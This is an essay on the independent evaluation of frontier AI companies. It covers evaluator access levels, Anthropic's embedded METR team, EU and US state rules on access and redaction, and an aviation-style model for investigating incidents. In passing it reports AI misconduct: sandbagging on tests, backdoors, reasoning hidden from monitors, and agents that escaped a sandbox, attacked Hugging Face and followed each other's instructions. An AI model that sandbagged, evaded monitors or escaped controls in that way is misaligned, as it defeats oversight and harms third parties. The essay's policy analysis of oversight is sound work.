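The best evidence of what selective publication can do comes from *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008). Companies must submit their trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply to sell a drug, so the researchers had an unusual chance to compare what the regulator saw with what doctors could read. They identified 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

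| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Doctors who read all the published papers would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA considered 51% positive. The published papers also made the drugs look 32% more effective, on average, than the FDA's data did. The drugs still worked better than a placebo in the full data, but doctors would have overestimated how well they worked and how consistently the trials had shown it. The researchers couldn't tell how far the companies, the authors or the journals were responsible for the missing papers, so the study shows the harm from selective publication but doesn't prove that contractual vetoes caused it.

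The comparison with AI holds best for incentives, because in both fields a company that profits from a product controls much of the evidence about its dangers, and outsiders need its cooperation to do their work. The comparison also suggests that readers should not expect authors to volunteer the terms they accepted. METR has been considerably more open about those terms than the trial authors, since it regularly states what a company could redact or veto.

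The comparison with drug trials holds less well for the effects of missing evidence. A trial has a planned outcome and a fixed comparison, so a later researcher can tell when someone has replaced a disappointing result with a better one. An AI risk assessment combines many kinds of evidence, and two honest evaluators may disagree about what the main result should have been. AI companies also have a reason for secrecy that drug companies mostly lack, because publishing a way past a model's safeguards could help someone misuse it. The 32% figure therefore can't serve as an estimate of how much AI companies' redactions distort the public's view of risk.

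Universities have also been in a better position to refuse. *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (Mello, Clarridge and Studdert, 2005) reports a survey of administrators at 107 US medical schools. More than 85% said they would not approve a contract that let a sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether to publish the results. A drug company that dislikes those terms can approach another school, but most will give it the same answer. An AI company that dislikes METR's terms has few other evaluators to choose from, but it can decide to have no evaluation at all.

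## Access standards, secure arrangements and evaluators inside companies

AI evaluators have begun to agree on what they need, though they don't yet have common terms as American medical schools do. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, issued a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. The evaluator must have enough technical access for what it is assessing. Where relevant, it should also get the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), information about training, the company's own test results and any weaknesses the company knows of.

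*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that AEF-1 doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. The paper proposes three levels of access, partly to give a concrete meaning to the "appropriate" access that an EU code of practice calls for.

### Three levels of access

The levels combine access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model prompts and read its replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings and lets the evaluator fine-tune it. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change the model's internal calculations.

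| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access before release, with raw chains of thought, versions without safety training, and filters that the evaluator can switch off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, the probability of each piece of output, the filters' responses | The model's internal activity, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, the filters themselves |
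| Information | System prompt, sensitive subjects in the training data, statements about the company's own tests, performance of safeguards | Connections to tools and data, settings used when the model runs, detailed test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, thresholds at which filters act |
| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |
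| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Models whose release depends on the results |

Without access before release, an evaluator can test only the released product. With the first level of access, it can find a dangerous ability before the public gets the model, and the chain of thought helps it tell whether the model is refusing to do something or is unable to. But failing to find an ability does little to show that the model lacks it. Suppose a model gives a working answer to a dangerous question once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, and would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

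At the second level, an evaluator who knows a correct answer can see the probability that the model would give it. Fine-tuning is even more useful, because failure after further training on the relevant material is much better evidence that a model lacks an ability than failure under different prompts alone.

The third level helps evaluators detect sandbagging, which is when a model does badly on a test on purpose. A sandbagging model's answers can look the same as a weaker model's, but its internal activity may differ. Researchers have had some success with white-box methods, which examine this activity, on models that anyone can download, but Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator trying them on a closed model. Full transcripts also let the evaluator check the company's own test results, whereas the second level provides only a description of how the company got them.

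When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, companies often failed to provide even the first level of access. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues nonetheless argue that companies could clearly provide the second level, because existing safeguards can address most of the added risk. They relied on public information, so some evaluators may have had better access than they could reveal.

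When a company gives evaluators extensive access of one kind, that doesn't always make up for limiting another. For example, a backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. According to Charnock and colleagues, even with the full training data, an evaluator who can only send prompts will find one very hard to detect.

The levels apply to tests for dangerous abilities, so they leave out the company records and staff interviews that METR needed for its study of Anthropic's research. They also don't cover publication, so an evaluator with the third level of access could still need the company's permission to publish anything.

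*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and others, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They range from audits of limited length to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Deep access doesn't guarantee high assurance. An evaluator with deep access for one month may learn a great deal about a model but can't vouch for what the company does with it the next month. Readers would need to know both the level of access and the level of assurance, as well as who had final say over the text.

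### Examining evidence without taking it away

A company that accepts these standards has to show outsiders material it would rather keep private. It can do so in several ways without giving up control of that material.

The simplest secure arrangement is a reading room on the company's premises, where the evaluator reads documents under supervision and takes no copies away. Other industries do this routinely. Because the evaluator keeps no documents, this addresses the concern that its computers will leak them, and much of the lawyers' concern that a court will order it to hand them over. It protects trade secrets less well, because the evaluator can't forget a training method after reading about it. Reading is also slow. Nobody could have read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack this way in six days, so an evaluator may need to run its own software in the room. Another drawback is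 that the company can see which files the evaluator opens and infer what it suspects.

In a secure remote environment, the model and data stay on the company's servers, and the evaluator works through an interface that permits some operations and blocks others. The company can log every command and set the account to expire automatically. This largely addresses the concern that someone will steal the model's weights, and Charnock and colleagues think it makes even white-box access much safer. An evaluator can still work out some details of a model's size and design from the probabilities the model returns. Evaluators also face a risk, because a company that can watch the tests can learn their private tasks and, deliberately or not, train its next model on them.

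A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer where neither side can see what the other has put in, could protect both the company and the evaluator. But enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large models.

The evaluator can also design a test and let the company run it. For example, without reading any transcripts, the evaluator could ask what share of known incidents the company's monitor caught last month. This keeps almost everything confidential, including weights, training methods and users' conversations. But the evaluator has to trust that the company ran the test as written, on the right model, and reported the first result rather than the best of several. The evaluator can reduce the need for trust by fixing the rules beforehand and inspecting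 a random sample of the cases.

A test also shows only what it was designed to measure. OpenAI usefully repeated one of the Hugging Face investigators' checks on a larger sample, but the investigators could design that check only because they had already read some of the agents' messages.

Secure arrangements don't ease a company's worries about its reputation, because a bad finding is embarrassing however carefully the evaluator reached it. Readers benefit from an evaluator who has seen more of the evidence, though they see no more of it themselves.

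### Anthropic's commitment and the fight over terms

An evaluator embedded in a company may notice things that nobody thought to ask about. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on every frontier AI company to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". Under the proposal, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

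Amodei also wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon called for "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Both accounts could be true, because a company can give up its power over the full text and still define "confidential" so broadly that it controls most of the important content.

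On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the METR team had begun work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. News reports from that week mention no equivalent team at OpenAI. In earlier three-week placements, outsiders had found new weaknesses in both companies' internal monitoring systems.

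Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may criticise publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. CNA reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review. In September, Anthropic announced Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but the two had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report.

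Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides get used to each other. A new evaluator may well misunderstand what it sees, so it makes sense for Anthropic to comment on a first report. Requiring approval is harder to justify, because it gives an evaluator that already hopes for promotion to the next tier another reason to please Anthropic.

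### Which terms decide whether it works

Embedded evaluators should be much freer to choose their questions than METR was in its earlier reviews, because they can look up a document themselves and ask whoever wrote it. They would have to justify far fewer requests in advance. But the ban on discussing architecture could matter a lot. METR has relied on facts about architecture to judge how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, where a monitor might miss it. Anthropic could answer that question without revealing the design, and it would be a mistake to let the ban prevent this.

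**Freedom to publish** depends on what falls within the "narrow, predefined categories" that Anthropic can redact. The heavily redacted study of November 2026 doesn't show how broad those categories are, because it began earlier under separate terms. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic called that study "a good illustration of why we think evaluators are a good idea", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic's October announcement lists computing power and training as examples of information too sensitive to publish, and METR's study of acceleration used both. If the embedded team investigates the same subject, it may face similar redactions, but it will be able to say publicly if it thinks one is unjustified.

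Evaluators need to stay at a company long enough to check whether it keeps its promises. If a company says it will fix its monitoring by the spring, only an evaluator who is still there in the spring can see whether it did. Amodei's word "ongoing" suggests that Anthropic intends more than a short visit. However, evaluators who stay for a long time also make friends at the company and may come to see its habits as normal.

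**The power to end the arrangement** is the weakest point in Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. A bank can't send its examiners home, because their authority comes from the law. Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has at any time. Anthropic has announced METR's presence, so throwing the team out would arouse public suspicion, but it could more quietly stop inviting the evaluators to useful meetings. To guard against that, the team needs the right to report publicly when its access gets worse.

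### METR's proposal for public evidence

In late 2026, METR published a proposal on what the public needs to know about the risk of companies losing control of AI, and on how developers could work with METR to produce and share the evidence.

To assess alignment, METR wants to analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of a more serious problem. Evaluators can't tell this from a fall in incidents, so they need to know what the company trained its models on.

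On control, METR wants to know whether a company's internal agents could get away with causing serious harm. Good control is reassuring even if the evidence on alignment is poor, because a misaligned agent can do only limited damage if the company would catch it early. Finally, METR wants to know how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Fast progress makes any reassurance about alignment or control go out of date sooner. Judging by Anthropic's redactions in November, evidence about this speedup will be the hardest to publish.

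The day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access, CNA reports. Promptness matters because a company that can't veto a report may still be able to delay it until a newer model has made it irrelevant.

In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but AI evaluators have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. In her view, the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements whose basis nobody else can see.

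Cotra's argument conflicts with Anthropic's reason for inviting embedded evaluators. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. That is sensible if the evaluators already know how to judge the evidence, but if they don't, other researchers need to see enough of it to argue with them. Cotra's argument is strongest for incidents and safeguards, where outside experts could contribute a lot and a competitor would gain fairly little. It is weaker for training methods, where publication could speed up the development that worries her.

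### Objections

METR takes no payment, so the main burden on a company is its employees' time. Charnock and colleagues add that long evaluations can delay a release, and that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluator ends up testing the wrong version. They suggest a dedicated liaison, and standard terms so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every contract from scratch. Hurel and colleagues want the industry to agree on common access tiers for much the same reason. Embedded evaluators may cause less delay because they can start work while the company is still developing a model, rather than when it is nearly ready.

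Companies fear that embedded evaluators will take secrets to a rival. According to The Indian Express, the measures under discussion include having company employees watch the evaluators work and forbidding evaluators to work at two companies at once. Watching may protect some documents, but it would undermine interviews, since few employees will criticise their managers in front of a colleague. The ban on working at two companies is more reasonable, but it requires more evaluators. Four companies with six evaluators each would need 24, and none of them could compare companies from the inside.

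METR has had security failures, so the fear of leaks has some basis. But the six evaluators use Anthropic's computers, so less of Anthropic's information should end up on METR's systems. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that an information barrier also separates them from the rest of METR.

Gyges doubts that METR is independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. Anthropic's conditions say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but they don't rule out social ties. It is also debatable whether METR meets the condition about operational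 dependence, since it can't do this work without access that Anthropic controls.

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic despite these ties, and its openness about them is a reason to think it honest, but honest evaluators can still be too sympathetic to the company. Companies could reduce this problem by rotating the evaluators and admitting a second team from an organisation with different ties. Having someone other than the company choose the teams would help more.

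Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the job. People at METR seem to agree. A statement that Haggstrom quotes in *The situation we are in* describes METR and other independent groups as "woefully under-resourced". They struggle to build tests fast enough, respond to companies' safety claims and carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request. METR announced large new donations in August, but many of the people with the right skills already work for AI companies, which can pay them more.

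Consultancies such as Accenture can supply staff faster than a nonprofit can, but they may want other business from the companies they examine. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would ease the shortage of experts somewhat, because a few experts could design a test for less experienced people to run at every company. They are less useful for judging an unfamiliar incident or a new training method. The six METR employees can read only a small part of what Anthropic's staff and AI agents produce, so they will have to choose their subjects carefully even with access to every file.

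## Laws that require access or govern redaction

METR can work inside Anthropic only while Anthropic agrees. A law could require that kind of access and limit what a company may redact from the documents it publishes. Existing laws differ in whom a company must let in, what those people may see, what the company may redact, and what penalties it could face for refusing. The table compares these laws as of December 2026.

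| | Who must let an assessor in | What the assessor may see | What the company may redact | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A company with a general-purpose model on the EU market, if the Commission requests access | Whatever suits the evaluation, up to employee-level access, weights and source code | The Act protects secrets after the Commission has them, not from the Commission | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
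| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it, with two exceptions | "Adequate" access, information and time | From public summaries, sensitive commercial facts and details that would weaken safeguards | The Commission may investigate under the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Nothing | From published documents, trade secrets and matters of security, public safety or legal duty | Up to $1 million per violation of its other duties |
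| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Nothing | Much the same as in California | Fines for breaking its other duties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers, once a year from 2028 | What the auditor reasonably needs | Much the same, from the published audit report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

New York's law and most of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. The Commission, a regulator, has the most power of the assessors in the table. An independent evaluator such as METR gets access only if a company chooses it, even where the law requires the company to choose an assessor.

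### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice say they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

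These companies must evaluate their models, but the duty to use outsiders comes from the Code, a voluntary way of complying with the Act. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless it is about as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce. A company that offered poor terms might also fail to find a qualified evaluator willing to do the work.

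The Code calls for "adequate" access, which includes, "as appropriate", the model's internal activity, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant training data and past test results. The Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most tests. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose matching their three levels of access to those three standards, but their proposal is not binding.

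The lowest standard is a little circular, because the Code defines best practice as what the companies accept as best. If every company gave evaluators only prompts and replies, a company could argue that this was best practice. The Commission would have a good answer, since the Code also requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, which evaluators can't achieve with only prompts and replies. But nobody will know how much access "appropriate" guarantees until the Commission enforces the requirement against a company that gave too little.

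Under the Code, a company reporting to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, must attach its evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and in a way that leaves evaluators in control of publishing their findings. An NDA that gives the company approval of the whole text is hard to reconcile with this requirement, or with the Code's definition of an independent evaluator as someone free from the company's control "in reaching conclusions". A company could argue that it controls only what the evaluator publishes, not what the evaluator concludes, and the definition's wording leaves some room for that.

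Evaluators have better terms once a model is on the market. Signatories must then give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. The company may not train on the tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who publish, as long as they follow rules on user data, public safety and disclosure. Those rules may not let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. None of the other instruments in the table comes as close to a right to publish. But the company selects the evaluators, using criteria it must publish, and the promise doesn't cover models it uses only internally.

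### What the Commission can see

Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put the model on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. The report must describe the access that outside evaluators received, or the evaluators can describe it to the AI Office themselves. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. Five samples would usually not include a rare failure, but the AI Office can ask for more.

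Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself, either to judge compliance when a company's written answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the board of member states' representatives, and any request for access must state its purpose, reasons and deadline.

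The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules. The Commission may ask for weights, source code, the machines that run the model, and all levels of access that employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, and so what they suspect.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous twelve months. This could count against METR, which has had agreements with most of the leading developers. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but a company could cite them to object to the appointment.

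An expert evaluating for the Commission might see more than METR saw in its voluntary assessments but be able to publish less, because experts work on the Commission's behalf and must keep business secrets confidential. The public may learn only that the Commission closed a case or fined a company.

The regulation does have a good procedure for testing claims of secrecy. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify each claim, supply a version with the secrets removed, and briefly describe each removal. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also decide that the interest in disclosure is overriding. It then gives the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision and disclose the material no sooner than a week later. METR can criticise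 a redaction under its October agreement with Anthropic, but under this procedure the Commission can overrule the company. However, the procedure mainly serves companies' right to see the evidence against them, so it may not make more evidence public.

The Commission began using its new powers within weeks of gaining them, by sending AI companies requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Companies can face fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

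In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the AI Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the requests concerned the summer's hacking incidents, and that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). As of early December, the Commission was publicly known to have used its powers only to request information, not to evaluate models under Article 92.

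A fine of 3% of annual turnover is large enough to influence even a very large company. A company with €20 billion in turnover would pay €600 million. The AI Office's staffing may limit its work more than its legal powers do. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, with much higher pay for technical staff.

### Redaction under the state laws

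California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. The report must state to what extent outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require a company to use any.

A company may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full information for five years. A reader of a Californian document should at least be able to tell whether a redaction removed a trade secret or a security detail. A bare "[Appendix redacted]", like the one in an Anthropic risk report of February 2026, would probably not meet this requirement in a document covered by the law, unless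 any further description would itself do harm. The EU Code does not require a company to explain what it removes from its public summary.

Nobody outside the company routinely checks whether its stated reason is true. The rule also applies only to documents that developers publish to comply with the law. When OpenAI cut material from METR's reports, it used a power granted by contract. SB 53 doesn't limit that power or require the company to explain the cuts.

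Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that companies can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many companies had promised only to act "as appropriate", which makes it hard to prove that they broke the promise.

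New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither state requires independent audits.

Two other Californian bills address the supply of evaluators. As proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some legal protection if sued over harm. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors, with rules of conduct. The register would help people find auditors and complain about bad ones. Neither bill would require developers to give outside evaluators access. The legal protection in SB 813 might attract careful companies to certification, but it could also encourage certifiers to compete by being lenient.

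### Annual audits in Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois requires companies to give an outsider access. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer except its fee, which cannot depend on the result.

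The auditor gets the material it reasonably needs but must follow the company's security and confidentiality rules. According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days. The published version must describe and justify the redactions "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The company must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

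DLA Piper also notes that the Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The EU regulator can read material that the public can't, whereas Illinois may see little more than the public does. The person who has read everything in Illinois is paid by the company and bound by its confidentiality rules. The attorney general could presumably demand the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue. Requiring companies to send the state the unredacted report in confidence would fix this with fairly little effort.

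WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* quotes John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, who said an early version of the bill would not have stopped his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Later amendments clarified who could be an auditor, but TechNet, an industry group, still objected to what the bill required of private auditors.

The audit may also cover less than the word suggests, because auditors will mainly check whether a company follows the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. A company with vague promises could pass the audit every year. The audit could still be useful for specific promises, such as a commitment to test every new model before internal use, because an auditor can compare the test records with the dates when staff began using each model.

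The voluntary accord that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. A company that breaks these promises faces no fine, and nobody can sue to obtain a missing report. The promises might still improve the companies' behaviour, particularly if customers or investors ask about them.

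### What the laws would have compelled after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI found on 20 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under the EU Code, a signatory must send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, so OpenAI's report would have been due by 25 July. The signatory must update the report at least every four weeks and provide a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final version must analyse the root cause, including factors that contributed to what the model did. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act.

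A root cause analysis could in principle cover the most important thing METR had to leave out of its inquiry, the causes in training. But OpenAI would write the analysis itself and send it to officials, and the Code doesn't require the company to publish it or let an outside investigator check it.

According to Euronews, legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. One likely reason is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. The exemption is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a much smaller part. If the Commission can establish that the Act applies, it could ask for access to the main model and for records from before 26 June, both of which METR lacked. If it can't, its powers may cover GPT-5.6 Sol much better than the main model.

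California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, companies have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, but these are generally incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. KQED says that this exception applies to the kind of test OpenAI was running, which is debatable because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But METR found few signs that the agents meant to deceive people, so the incident may not have qualified anyway. Any report would have gone to the emergency office rather than to the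 public.

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. A similar attack in 2027 would trigger their 72-hour deadlines only if it met their definitions of an incident, and the Illinois law generally follows California's. An Illinois audit might later reveal that OpenAI had broken its own rules on internal use, if those rules were specific enough, but this could be many months after the attack. The auditor would have no particular duty to work out what caused the attack.

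None of these laws would have required OpenAI to give METR and Redwood access, allow them more time or let them publish their findings. The voluntary inquiry gave the public more than the law guaranteed, because OpenAI's agreement with METR made extracts from the agents' messages public. Even the EU's reporting rules would have produced only a confidential file.

### Investigating AI incidents like air accidents

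Aviation offers a well-developed model for the compulsory investigations that some critics of the OpenAI inquiry want. Under the treaty rules on international flights, the country where an airliner crashes must investigate, solely to prevent further accidents and not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can take records and compel witnesses to testify. It invites the manufacturer and the airline to help because they know the aircraft best, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself.

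An equivalent body for AI would choose the questions and dates. If one had existed in July, it could have ordered OpenAI to preserve the agents' messages immediately, traced the earlier message boards back to May, and examined whether training had taught agents to obey each other. It could also have insisted on running the main model in a secure environment. OpenAI's staff would have explained the records, as they did for METR, but would not have decided which ones mattered.

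Aviation law also protects sensitive evidence without hiding the findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board may not release cockpit recordings, but it publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. An AI investigator could similarly publish the parts of a raw chain of thought that show what an agent intended and keep the rest from competitors. Neither side in an American lawsuit for damages can use the board's report as evidence, so companies have less reason to fight its conclusions. Victims can still obtain the underlying facts by other means. Without some similar protection, an AI company's lawyers would probably advise employees to tell investigators as little as possible.

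The Commission already has many of the powers a separate investigator would need, but it is a poor substitute for one because it can also fine the company. An engineer who tells the Commission about a mistake in training may be giving it evidence for a fine. A separate investigator could share safety findings with the Commission while keeping interviews confidential, although confidentiality would need an exception for serious crimes.

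The cost depends mostly on how many incidents the body investigates. Fully investigating each of the 44 incidents that METR had documented by May would be wasteful. A sensible threshold for a full investigation might be unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, or an escape from a test environment that the company failed to notice within a day. Lesser cases could go into a shared register so that investigators could spot patterns. Each full investigation would probably still cost much more than the brief Hugging Face inquiry.

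Expertise is a harder problem. Air investigators can compare a failed part with its approved design, but there is no such reference for an AI agent's motives. Still, UK AISI has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching people directly and paying much more than government usually does. An investigator could also borrow staff from METR or Redwood, if it chose the staff and they had no current agreement with the company involved.

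Trade secrets are a weak reason to keep evidence from an official investigator, who could face prosecution for leaking a training method. The company has a better case against publication, because an honest account of the cause may require describing some of how it trained the model. An investigator could publish that a reward for cooperation made agents follow each other's instructions without publishing the full training method. If even that would reveal too much, an official rather than the company should decide what to withhold, using a procedure like the Commission's.

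Speed is another weakness of the comparison. Major air accident reports often take more than a year, by which time an AI company may have replaced the model several times. Aviation investigators partly make up for the delay by issuing preliminary reports within about 30 days and making urgent safety recommendations before they finish. An AI investigator would need to do both, and also find out whether newer models had inherited the same training.

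The aviation treaty also determines which country leads an investigation and which others may take part. No treaty does this for AI. When agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's took over a German website, Germany and the United States could each claim the right to lead the investigation, but an American company held the models and most of the records.
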